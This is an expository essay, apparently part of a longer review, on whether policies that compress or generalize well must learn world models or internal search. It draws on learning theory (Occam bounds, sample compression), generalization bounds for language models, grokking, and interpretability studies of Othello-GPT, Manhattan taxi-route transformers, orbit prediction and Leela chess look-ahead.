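The third program is nearly as short as the second, and by the fourth decision it has done less work in total. But after start-up it could delete the wiring and still act perfectly without predicting anything. So on this board, a limit on description length favours storing the wiring, but it hardly affects whether the program consults it for each decision or only once at the start. A limit on circuit size favours the inverse, since a circuit needs at most about a million gates to multiply by it.

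### Does compression favour search?

This trade-off matters for the claim in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that pressure for compact policies favours ones that search. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Besides the maze, their examples include chess, where a tree search guided by rules of thumb works well across an enormous number of positions.

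This is often right for description length, as the board with 1,000 lights shows, but a search is not always the shortest program. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Altair's left-wall rule is enough for mazes without loops, and the rule for the parity process is another example.

They also expect penalizing run time to have the opposite effect from penalizing length, because a run-time penalty rewards a training process for working out useful rules in advance. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be an optimizer.

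Their other argument for search is about the variety of tasks. Suppose a world has *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply a total of *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. A policy that can supply *x* bits itself at run time costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce, and the rest of the training is divided among the tasks. Each task then receives

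(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits.

If *f*(*x*) = 10*x*, for example, each extra bit of search adds one bit to every task and takes away 10/*N*, so search is worthwhile when there are more than ten kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that every task needs a completely different policy. It fails on the switchboard, where a single inverse matrix serves every task. Variety favours search only if the tasks have no such shared solution.

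It is also unclear how far the compression argument applies to neural networks. Evolution selects DNA, which is much smaller than the brain it helps to build, so there is pressure to describe the brain briefly. Hubinger and colleagues note that training selects a network's weights directly and creates no such bottleneck. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of calculation before each output, unless it can save intermediate results and continue from them. This limit resembles a limit on circuit size, which can favour direct rules over search.

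Finally, a search program might be the best policy available but hard for training to find. Gradient descent needs each small step to help, but much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. Training can sometimes overcome this obstacle, since researchers have found planning in some networks that learned to play games.

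## What success on unseen cases adds

Training covers only a small part of a policy's world. If the policy then handles vastly more cases than it trained on, it can't just have memorized the answers, and one might infer that it has learned how its world works. This version of the argument relies on success on unseen cases instead of a limit on size. The two are connected, because learning theorists have proved that short policies tend to generalize.

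### The Occam bound

Suppose someone draws *m* tasks independently at random from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *k*-bit policy that gets all *m* right has an error rate, on further tasks from the same source, of at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

Blumer and colleagues published results of this kind in the 1980s and named them after Occam's razor. The proof is short:

1. Take a policy that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of tasks. The chance that it gets *m* random tasks right is below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
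2. There are at most 2^*k* policies of *k* bits. The chance that any of the bad ones gets every sample right is therefore at most 2^*k* × e^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

On the switchboard with 20 lights, the inverse-matrix program stores 400 bits. Its code for multiplying doesn't count toward this total if the programmer wrote it before seeing any samples. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (277.3 + 4.6) / 10,000, or about 2.8 percent.

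For the 2.6-megabyte difference table, the same formula gives an error rate of at most 1,454, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. A bound below 1 would require about 14.5 million samples, or 14 for every row of the table. A learner that fills in each row when it sees the answer would have completed less than 1 percent of the table after 10,000 samples, so the lack of a useful bound isn't just a weakness of the proof.

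In general, the bound is informative only if the policy is smaller than about 1.44 bits per sample. A policy that stores the 20-bit answer to every sample is always too large.

The bound can also be far too loose. On the switchboard, the answer to a sum of tasks is the sum of their answers, so 27 random samples are enough to determine the whole inverse with 99 percent probability.

Shortness matters in the proof only because there are few short strings. Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that any sufficiently small set of rules gives the same guarantee, however long and complicated the rules are. For example, suppose someone writes out 1,000 difference tables before seeing any samples, and one of them gets all 10,000 samples right. Picking one table out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, so the bound limits that table's error to about 0.1 percent, even though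 the table fills 2.6 megabytes.

### From general to short

The Occam bound gives a reason to expect short policies to generalize. The argument needs the converse, that policies that generalize are short, and this fails for individual policies. A learner could take 27 samples from the switchboard, work out the inverse, use it to fill in the full table of 2.7 terabytes, and delete everything else. The result would be a lookup table that is right in about a trillion situations, nearly all of them new. The regularity that made this possible was in the learner, which assumed that toggles add up.

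But the table does have a short description. The learning program and the 27 samples, which take 1,080 bits, are enough to reproduce it exactly. So any policy that a short learning program produces from few samples has a short description, however much space the policy itself takes up. If the program makes random choices, the description must include their results. The program has to be short because one with the full table built in could ignore its samples and generalize just as well.

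Learning theorists have also studied the converse, which is whether a class of rules that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient method for fitting the samples with short rules. Board and Pitt proved in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1990) that many natural classes do. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) lists decision trees, Boolean circuits and finite automata among them. In all these classes, adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class.

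Board and Pitt's construction runs the original learner on random draws from the samples. If the learner reaches 99 percent accuracy on 10,000 samples, its rule is wrong on at most 100 of them, and a list of exceptions can correct those. The construction requires greater accuracy as the number of samples increases, so the rule and its exceptions together grow more slowly than the data. In the original version, their combined size could also depend on the permitted probability of failure, and Keinath-Esmail removes that dependence. The theorem guarantees that a method for finding short rules exists, but not that the original learner's rules are short. The short rules may also be partly lookup tables, because they can include a list of exceptions.

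The converse can also be stated as a question about how many samples we need to keep. Suppose a rule labels points on a map as positive if they fall inside a certain rectangle. Out of a million labelled points, we need to keep only the four positive ones that lie farthest north, south, east and west. The smallest rectangle containing those four points classifies all million correctly. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth called this a sample compression scheme in 1986. They proved that a class of rules with such a scheme is learnable, and asked whether every learnable class has one.

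The answer for yes-or-no rules depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, *d* is four. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that every class with a finite VC dimension has a scheme that keeps a fixed number of samples, but that number was exponential in *d*. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number to order *d*² log² *d*, with a proof that an AI system at Google found.

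So learnable classes are compressible in this sense, but the result needn't look like a model. Cai and colleagues' scheme rebuilds a rule as a weighted vote of up to (*k* + 1)^*d* rules from the class, where *k* is now the number of samples kept. For *k* = 100 and *d* = 5, the vote can include about ten billion rules. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the rebuilding takes.

Nearest-neighbour prediction generalizes without compressing anything. Suppose a policy has to turn the heating on below 20°C. It stores 1,000 temperatures, drawn at random from between 10 and 30°C, with the right action for each, and copies the action stored for the temperature closest to the current one. It can make mistakes only between the two stored temperatures on either side of 20°C, so on average it gets about one reading in 2,000 wrong. Storing only those two temperatures would produce the same behaviour,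 but the policy keeps all 1,000, and it gets longer and more accurate with more data.

### The effective size of large networks

Large neural networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly, although nothing they could learn from it would help with new pictures. The same networks generalized well when trained on the true labels, so the number of parameters couldn't explain the difference.

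Researchers have since tried to measure how much information a trained network actually holds. A version of the Occam bound that allows for training errors says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new samples ≤ error in training + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*),

where *L* is the length in bits of a compressed description of the network. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a huge network can have a good bound if it compresses well.

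Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first generalization bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. They started from random weights that a short seed can reproduce, and limited training to changes that a short list of numbers could describe. For a model with 124 million parameters, they guaranteed that its best guess at the next token would be wrong at most 96.41 percent of the time, against 99.99 percent for random guessing. The restriction made the models worse, and they often wrote ungrammatical text.

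That bound treated each document as one sample. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, and obtained informative bounds for models that write good text and have up to 70 billion parameters. These models needed no compression beyond storing each weight with fewer bits. In another test, stronger compression damaged a model's recall of memorized facts faster than its ability to recognize structured patterns. This fits the idea that patterns take less room to store than facts.

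Storing weights with fewer bits still gives a description that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The switchboard's 27 samples suggest an alternative, describing a network by how it learned. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each batch of training data, using the current network's predictions to shorten the message, and both then train on that batch. The receiver ends up with the data and an exact copy of the trained network. The total length of the messages, minus the length needed to send the same data using the finished network, gives an estimate of the information in the network itself.

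*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applied this estimate to models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The estimated information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If that trend continues, a model with a hundred times as many parameters would hold only about ten times as much information.

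The subtraction isn't rigorous, and *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an actual code. A "student" network generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a "teacher" network that trains on real data selects among them. The code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two networks nearly agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same accuracy, even with a hundred times as many parameters. The code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher.

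These results support the premise that some very large networks are small by description length. They reveal little about how the networks work, because the receiver recovers a network by repeating its training. The 2.7-terabyte table also has a short code of this kind.

It is less clear why training finds compressible networks when the same architecture could memorize. Lotfi and Finzi's paper points to a bias towards simplicity, citing evidence that language models give higher probability to simple number sequences even before training. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor applies to networks with far more parameters than they need. In their experiments on two standard image datasets, the prequential estimate of a network's information correlated above 0.9 with the gap between its training and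 test performance.

### What a learner with limited time can extract

Description length ignores running time, but real learners have only so much computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited time can find in data. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, take the one that minimizes

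|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data *X* with its predictions. The length of the winning program is the data's *epiplexity*. The second term is the randomness that remains for this learner. A stream from a cryptographic generator has almost no epiplexity, although a short program produced it, because no efficient learner can find the pattern.

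Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Although all the rules are equally short, the networks quickly mastered rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, and made no progress on rule 30, which looks random. On rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, they kept improving with more computation and extracted the most structure.

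Finzi and colleagues then compared two networks that predicted rule 54, one that had to give the final row directly and one that could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its description grew longer as it improved. They suggest that it was learning the moving patterns and how these collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the network that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly.

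If that interpretation is right, the most compact model of this world is useful only to a learner with time to run it, and a learner with less time needs to store more regularities. The switchboard with 1,000 lights has the same trade-off, since the wiring takes far fewer bits to store than the inverse but requires far more computation per decision.

Structure that a network learns for one task can help with another. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to read a chess game's moves and then its final position, and others to read the final position first and then work out the moves. The second order is harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups did equally well at chess puzzles, but the networks trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any given new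 task, since the structure might be irrelevant to it.

### Grokking

In some small networks, researchers can watch memorization give way to a general method. The usual task is addition on a clock with *p* hours, where the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses a 97-hour clock, on which 95 + 5 gives 3. There are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. The networks train on 1,882 of them, and the other 7,527 test whether they have learned to add. A table of the training answers takes about 12,400 bits and has no answers for the other pairs, while the rule that covers every pair fits in a line of code.

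Networks often get every training pair right while failing on nearly all the others. If training continues, they may begin to get the unseen pairs right much later. Power and colleagues, who first described this, called it grokking. It depends on training with a fairly small share of the pairs, because networks trained on a larger share learn the rule without the long delay.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using the angle's sine and cosine. Standard trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine of the combined angle for *a* + *b*. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes a score proportional to

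cos(2π*f*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*),

which is highest when *c* is the right answer. It adds up these scores for several values of the whole number *f*, so that the right answer stands out clearly from its neighbours.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues propose that the delay arises because the network contains two competing circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The memorizing circuit develops faster, but the generalizing circuit can fit the training data equally well with smaller weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracks this shift by compressing networks at successive stages of training. The networks' complexity rises while they memorize and falls as they begin to generalize.

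Later experiments support the idea that weight size plays a role. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks that learned multiplication on the same clock needed much larger weights to memorize than networks that learned addition, and took about 3.5 times as long to generalize.

This is good evidence that pressure towards smaller weights can make a network replace a table with a rule. A shortage of room in the network had little to do with the change. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that doubling a network's width makes the change come about 1.2 times sooner, while 41 percent more training data, which leaves fewer rules that fit, makes it come twice as soon.

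*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the result as a highly compressed model of modular addition. It can also count as a transition model. If *a* is the position of a clock's hand and *b* is the number of hours to move it, the network predicts where the hand will end up. But the network has no goal and doesn't choose moves. Adding a program that tries every *b* and picks the one that leads to the wanted hour would turn it into a policy with a consulted model. A different policy could find the move by subtracting the present hour from the wanted one, without predicting anything.

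### New worlds

All these bounds assume that new samples come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that light 20 is already in the right state in all 10,000 of the switchboard's training tasks. The samples then do not constrain column 20 of the inverse. About a million different matrices fit them, and all of these matrices solve every further task from that source. When light 20 does have to change, all but one of them fail every time.

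The bounds for language models are narrower still. Lotfi and Kuang's version covers new continuations of passages from the training data, but not new passages. The 2025 bound from Finzi and colleagues has the same restriction.

Consulting a model doesn't automatically solve this problem. If an electrician rewires one switch, the inverse-matrix program fails whenever its plan includes that switch, which is half the time. The wiring program fails on the same tasks until someone corrects its record.

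Ruthenis tries to identify the environments in which a policy can't rely on stored responses alone. Ruthenis imagines a memory full of situations, each paired with a good action and spread out to cover the world as evenly as possible. A shallow pattern-matcher finds the stored situations that look most like the present one and blends their actions. Ruthenis assumes that the more two situations differ, the less likely an action that works in one is to work in the other. To perform well, the pattern-matcher therefore needs a stored situation close enough to the present one. In a large and varied world with exacting tasks, it will almost never have one. Ruthenis concludes that some part of the policy then has to work out the state of the world and choose an action to suit it.

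The switchboard seems to be this kind of world. Two tasks that differ by one light have different answers. A nearest-neighbour policy with 10,000 stored tasks is therefore right on less than 1 percent of all tasks, and blending between similar tasks would not help.

Yet the inverse matrix is a collection of stored responses, one for each light. These 20 cases cover a million tasks, most of which look nothing like any of the 20, because the program combines them by a rule that suits this world. Ruthenis's assumption about distance excludes this kind of reuse, so the argument works only against policies that rely on resemblance to stored cases.

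Ruthenis also uses "world model" for an estimate of the world's present state, as distinct from a transition model. On the switchboard the policy can see every light, so it has such an estimate without learning anything. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the argument needs a suitable measure of distance between situations, and that it isn't clear which measures would work. If we called two tasks close whenever their answers were similar, stored cases would help with many more unseen tasks, but the policy would need to know the answers to measure the distance.

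The test is harder when the wiring changes from board to board. There are about 10⁶¹ ways to wire 20 switches to three lights each, too many for any collection of stored answers to cover. A policy can still succeed on every solvable board without learning any wiring. It presses one switch at a time, in an order that runs through all 1,048,576 combinations, and stops when the wanted pattern appears. It needs only a 20-bit counter and a way to recognize the pattern, but it may need a million presses. A policy with only one attempt can't search this way, and would need the kind of memory that Wentworth's theorem describes.

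## What has been found inside trained networks

Training produces policies that nobody designed, and some are far smaller than a lookup table for the same task would be. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind call brute-force memorization of chess futile and train a transformer that plays without a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a comparable network, from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess while processing each position only once. That network has 109 million parameters, and a table with a single bit for each legal position would be more than 10³⁵ times larger.

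Search still played a large part in producing this skill. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from a conventional engine's evaluations of moves, and Leela's network learned to imitate the recorded results of a search program (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026). Leela's network may have learned patterns in good moves or learned to look ahead internally, and we can't tell which from its size.

### Four tests

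Ordinary performance can't separate a consulted model from compressed regularities, since all the switchboard's programs behave alike. Researchers can learn more by interfering with a network or with its task:

- Change the network's internal record of the situation, and see whether its actions change to match.
- Change one rule of the world, and see whether one local edit inside the network repairs its behaviour.
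- Allow more computation before each action, and see whether the actions improve.
- Set a new kind of goal without retraining, and see whether the network can pursue it.

Three programs for the 20-light switchboard show what these tests can detect. The trial-and-error program stores the wiring and predicts the result of one switch combination after another until a prediction matches the target.

| Test | Inverse matrix | Wiring and solver | Wiring and trial and error |
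|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one light in the program's record of the board | Presses change to match | Presses change to match | Presses change to match |
| Rewire one switch | Repair can take dozens of edits | Repair takes one edit | Repair takes one edit |
| Allow more time | No effect | No effect | Solves more tasks, if time was short |
| Ask for as many lit lights as three presses can give | Needs a new method | Needs a new method, which could use the wiring | Needs only a new way to score outcomes |

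Even the inverse matrix passes the test of editing the record, although it never predicts anything, so passing shows that a program uses a record of the world's present state, but not that it uses a transition model. Rewiring a switch most clearly distinguishes the inverse matrix from the other two. Extra time helps only programs that improve their answers gradually, and some of those might do so without predicting outcomes.

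### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves and did not include board positions or the rules.

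On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorization of games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions that legal play could produce, the predictions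 averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The original predictions, compared with the same legal moves, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the Othello network's record of the board is simpler than the original probes suggested. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and adding a vector to its activations is enough to change a disc's recorded owner.

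A probe can guess much of an Othello board without information about flips, because the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions based only on who played where and how long ago. It concludes that the world-model claim holds most strongly for the "mine or yours" form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven families of language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and reports further support for the claim.

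Othello-GPT thus has a record of the present board and uses it. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes each variant of Othello by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. The probes find the board, not this last rule, which is the transition model. The network must apply that rule in some form to keep its record up to date, much as the smallest automaton for the dark switchboard does. But the network has no goal, and none of these experiments shows it predicting the result of a move it might choose. They are therefore evidence for a model that tracks the past, but not for a consulted model.

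*MetaOthello* and *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) both study networks on variants of the game with different rules. This is closer to the test of changing one rule, but that test also requires measuring how much of an already trained network has to change.

### Many small rules

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong argued that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite the post as evidence that the network learned many separate rules instead of a coherent world model.

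The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound. If E3 is empty, E4 holds an opposing disc and E5 holds one of the player's own, then E3 is a legal move, whatever the rest of the board looks like. About a thousand rules of this kind, one for each line of squares in each direction, determine the legal moves in every possible position. A network that had them all would have the complete rule for legal moves, as a list of cases. The disadvantage is that such a list is harder to change. If diagonal lines no longer counted, a programmer could delete one clause from a program, but the network would have to lose about a third of its rules.

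A collection of small rules can also be incomplete in ways that don't show up in ordinary play. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict Othello moves and then fine-tuned it to report the whole board. It often reported a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

They also tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a transformer on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

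This weakens the case for a general-purpose model that the network could apply to any goal, and it fits the view that the network has learned compressed regularities. It is still consistent with the experiments on Othello-GPT, because a network can store the board and use it to find legal moves without relying on it in new tasks.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how language models do arithmetic. They find neurons that each follow a simple numerical rule. For example, one neuron promotes answers such as 5, 05 and 005, which they classify as a rule for results between 4 and 6. Several rough rules can jointly pick out an exact answer. For 87 + 75, a rule favouring answers from 155 to 165 and another favouring answers that end in 2 leave only 162. Unlike Levesque's pamphlet, neither rule carries digits from column to column.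 This again supports the compressed-regularities reading, but only for what happens inside a network that answers at once, since a model that writes out its working can carry digits on the page.

A compact method can also be exact without simulating the world step by step. A transformer with a few layers can't update its record of the state once for every symbol in a long sequence, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a few layers processing the whole sequence in parallel can often replace the step-by-step updates of a finite automaton. Its experiments show that ordinary training finds such shortcuts.

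On the dark switchboard, for example, light 1 is on exactly when people have pressed switches 1 and 3 an odd number of times in total. A network can count those presses all at once, without working out which lights were on in between. An outsider could still recover the automaton from the network's answers, but the network itself contains this shorter rule instead.

### A street map of Manhattan

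In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consists of a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained some networks on the shortest routes and others on random walks. Given new pairs of starting point and destination, the shortest-route network produced the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

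The researchers then applied a test based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, scored 0.21 on a similar test with seating puzzles, even though it solved every puzzle that had enough clues.

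Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the impossible streets and flyovers.

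Detours revealed the shortest-route network's weakness most clearly. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, the share fell to 6 percent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51 percent of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly legal games after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Varied training data seems to matter a great deal.

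These results are weak evidence against the argument from compactness, because the taxi networks weren't small. The whole map fits in about 20 kilobytes. A table with a complete route for each of the 21 million pairs of starting point and destination would take about 300 megabytes. It would contain no map and no record of where the taxi is, so it would fail after a single detour. The shortest-route network has 89 million parameters, which at 32 bits each take up more space than the table. The network can't be exactly this table, since it found routes for pairs it had not trained on, but its size didn't require it to store a map.

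Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a much better map than its routes suggest. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could use probes to tell, at least 90 percent of the time, when the taxi was there. Other probes predicted which intersection a move would lead to, and were right 89 percent of the time on intersections left out of their training.

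The network also uses this information. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the encoded position with that of an intersection one move from the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from there. It chose that move in 8 percent of trials when they inserted the code for a random intersection instead.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the failures to the network losing track of its position. Its codes for thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, success under detours rose from 63 to 72 percent, so most of the failures remained.

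The network's overlapping codes also reflect the grouping that Vafa and colleagues saw in Othello. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, so mistaking one for another often doesn't make the next move illegal.

A network can therefore contain a better model than the one researchers recover from its behaviour. This doesn't seem to be true of the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections from its activations, and their probes predicted only 24 percent of its streets correctly.

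They also compared the random-walk network, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with a narrower one about a seventeenth of its size. The smaller network had a similar map and handled detours better, succeeding 78 percent of the time. The extra parameters weren't necessary for the map, and the choice of training data mattered much more than network size.

It is less clear whether the random-walk network uses its map to choose turns. It has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a code for the direction of the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. A driver who knows which turns are legal and which way the destination lies can do quite well without predicting where any route leads. The evidence therefore supports the view that the network tracks its position with a transition model but chooses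 turns using a compressed regularity, that moving towards the destination usually helps.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary motion learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to report the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers.

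By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program instead found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true positions, velocities and masses, the program found Newton's law every time.

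*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to make the predictions stable, and simplified the simulations.

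They then varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of each planet's ellipse with a score of about 0.998 out of 1, but scored only about 0.9 for the force. With two positions, the probes scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given more positions also made more accurate predictions.

Both networks had the information needed for either description. The force depends only on the planet's present position, and two successive positions largely determine the ellipse because the sun's mass is the same in all these simulations. Training therefore affected which quantities the network calculated in an easily readable form. The outcome changed because of a limit on how much of the past the network could use, not on its number of parameters.

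The network that fits ellipses has a compressed regularity that holds for whole orbits, so it predicts well as long as planets keep to their ellipses. If a passing star disturbed a planet, a program that calculated forces would only need to add one more force, while a program that continued ellipses would have no obvious place to make the correction. Vafa and colleagues' experiment shows that accurate prediction didn't produce a reusable law of gravitation, but it doesn't show that the network had no model of any kind. None of these networks chooses actions, so the experiments don't bear on whether a policy consults a model.

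### Looking ahead in chess

To find out whether Leela's network looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position.

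At layer 10 of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activations at the destination square of White's second move reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The researchers compared this with the effect of the other squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the square they had altered. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

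One part of the network often carries information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. Transformers control such transfers with attention weights, and this network calculates about 1.5 million weights for each position. Setting the single weight for this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less.

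Other parts follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. Jenner and colleagues blocked these parts from carrying information out of the square where the second move ends, so that the network could take the move into account but not its consequences. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. They also trained a probe that identified the second move 92 percent of the time.

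A stored pattern could explain some of this, since a rule such as "sacrifice on g6 if the rook can then reach h4" would also depend on both squares. Stored patterns less easily explain the parts of the network that follow the moves of pieces, because those parts encode what pieces can do and contribute to the choice in many different positions. The evidence therefore supports the view that the network uses a model of the game in these puzzles, at least in part.

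Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole algorithm, and they didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. Their puzzles are unusually difficult, and many involve sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finds that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and that it considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report that it pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel.

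But the look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" during its calculation, and concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Even a policy that uses an internal model may choose many of its actions by simpler rules.

### Planning in Sokoban

The most detailed evidence that a trained network uses a model of its world comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Even without walls, an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion possible arrangements.

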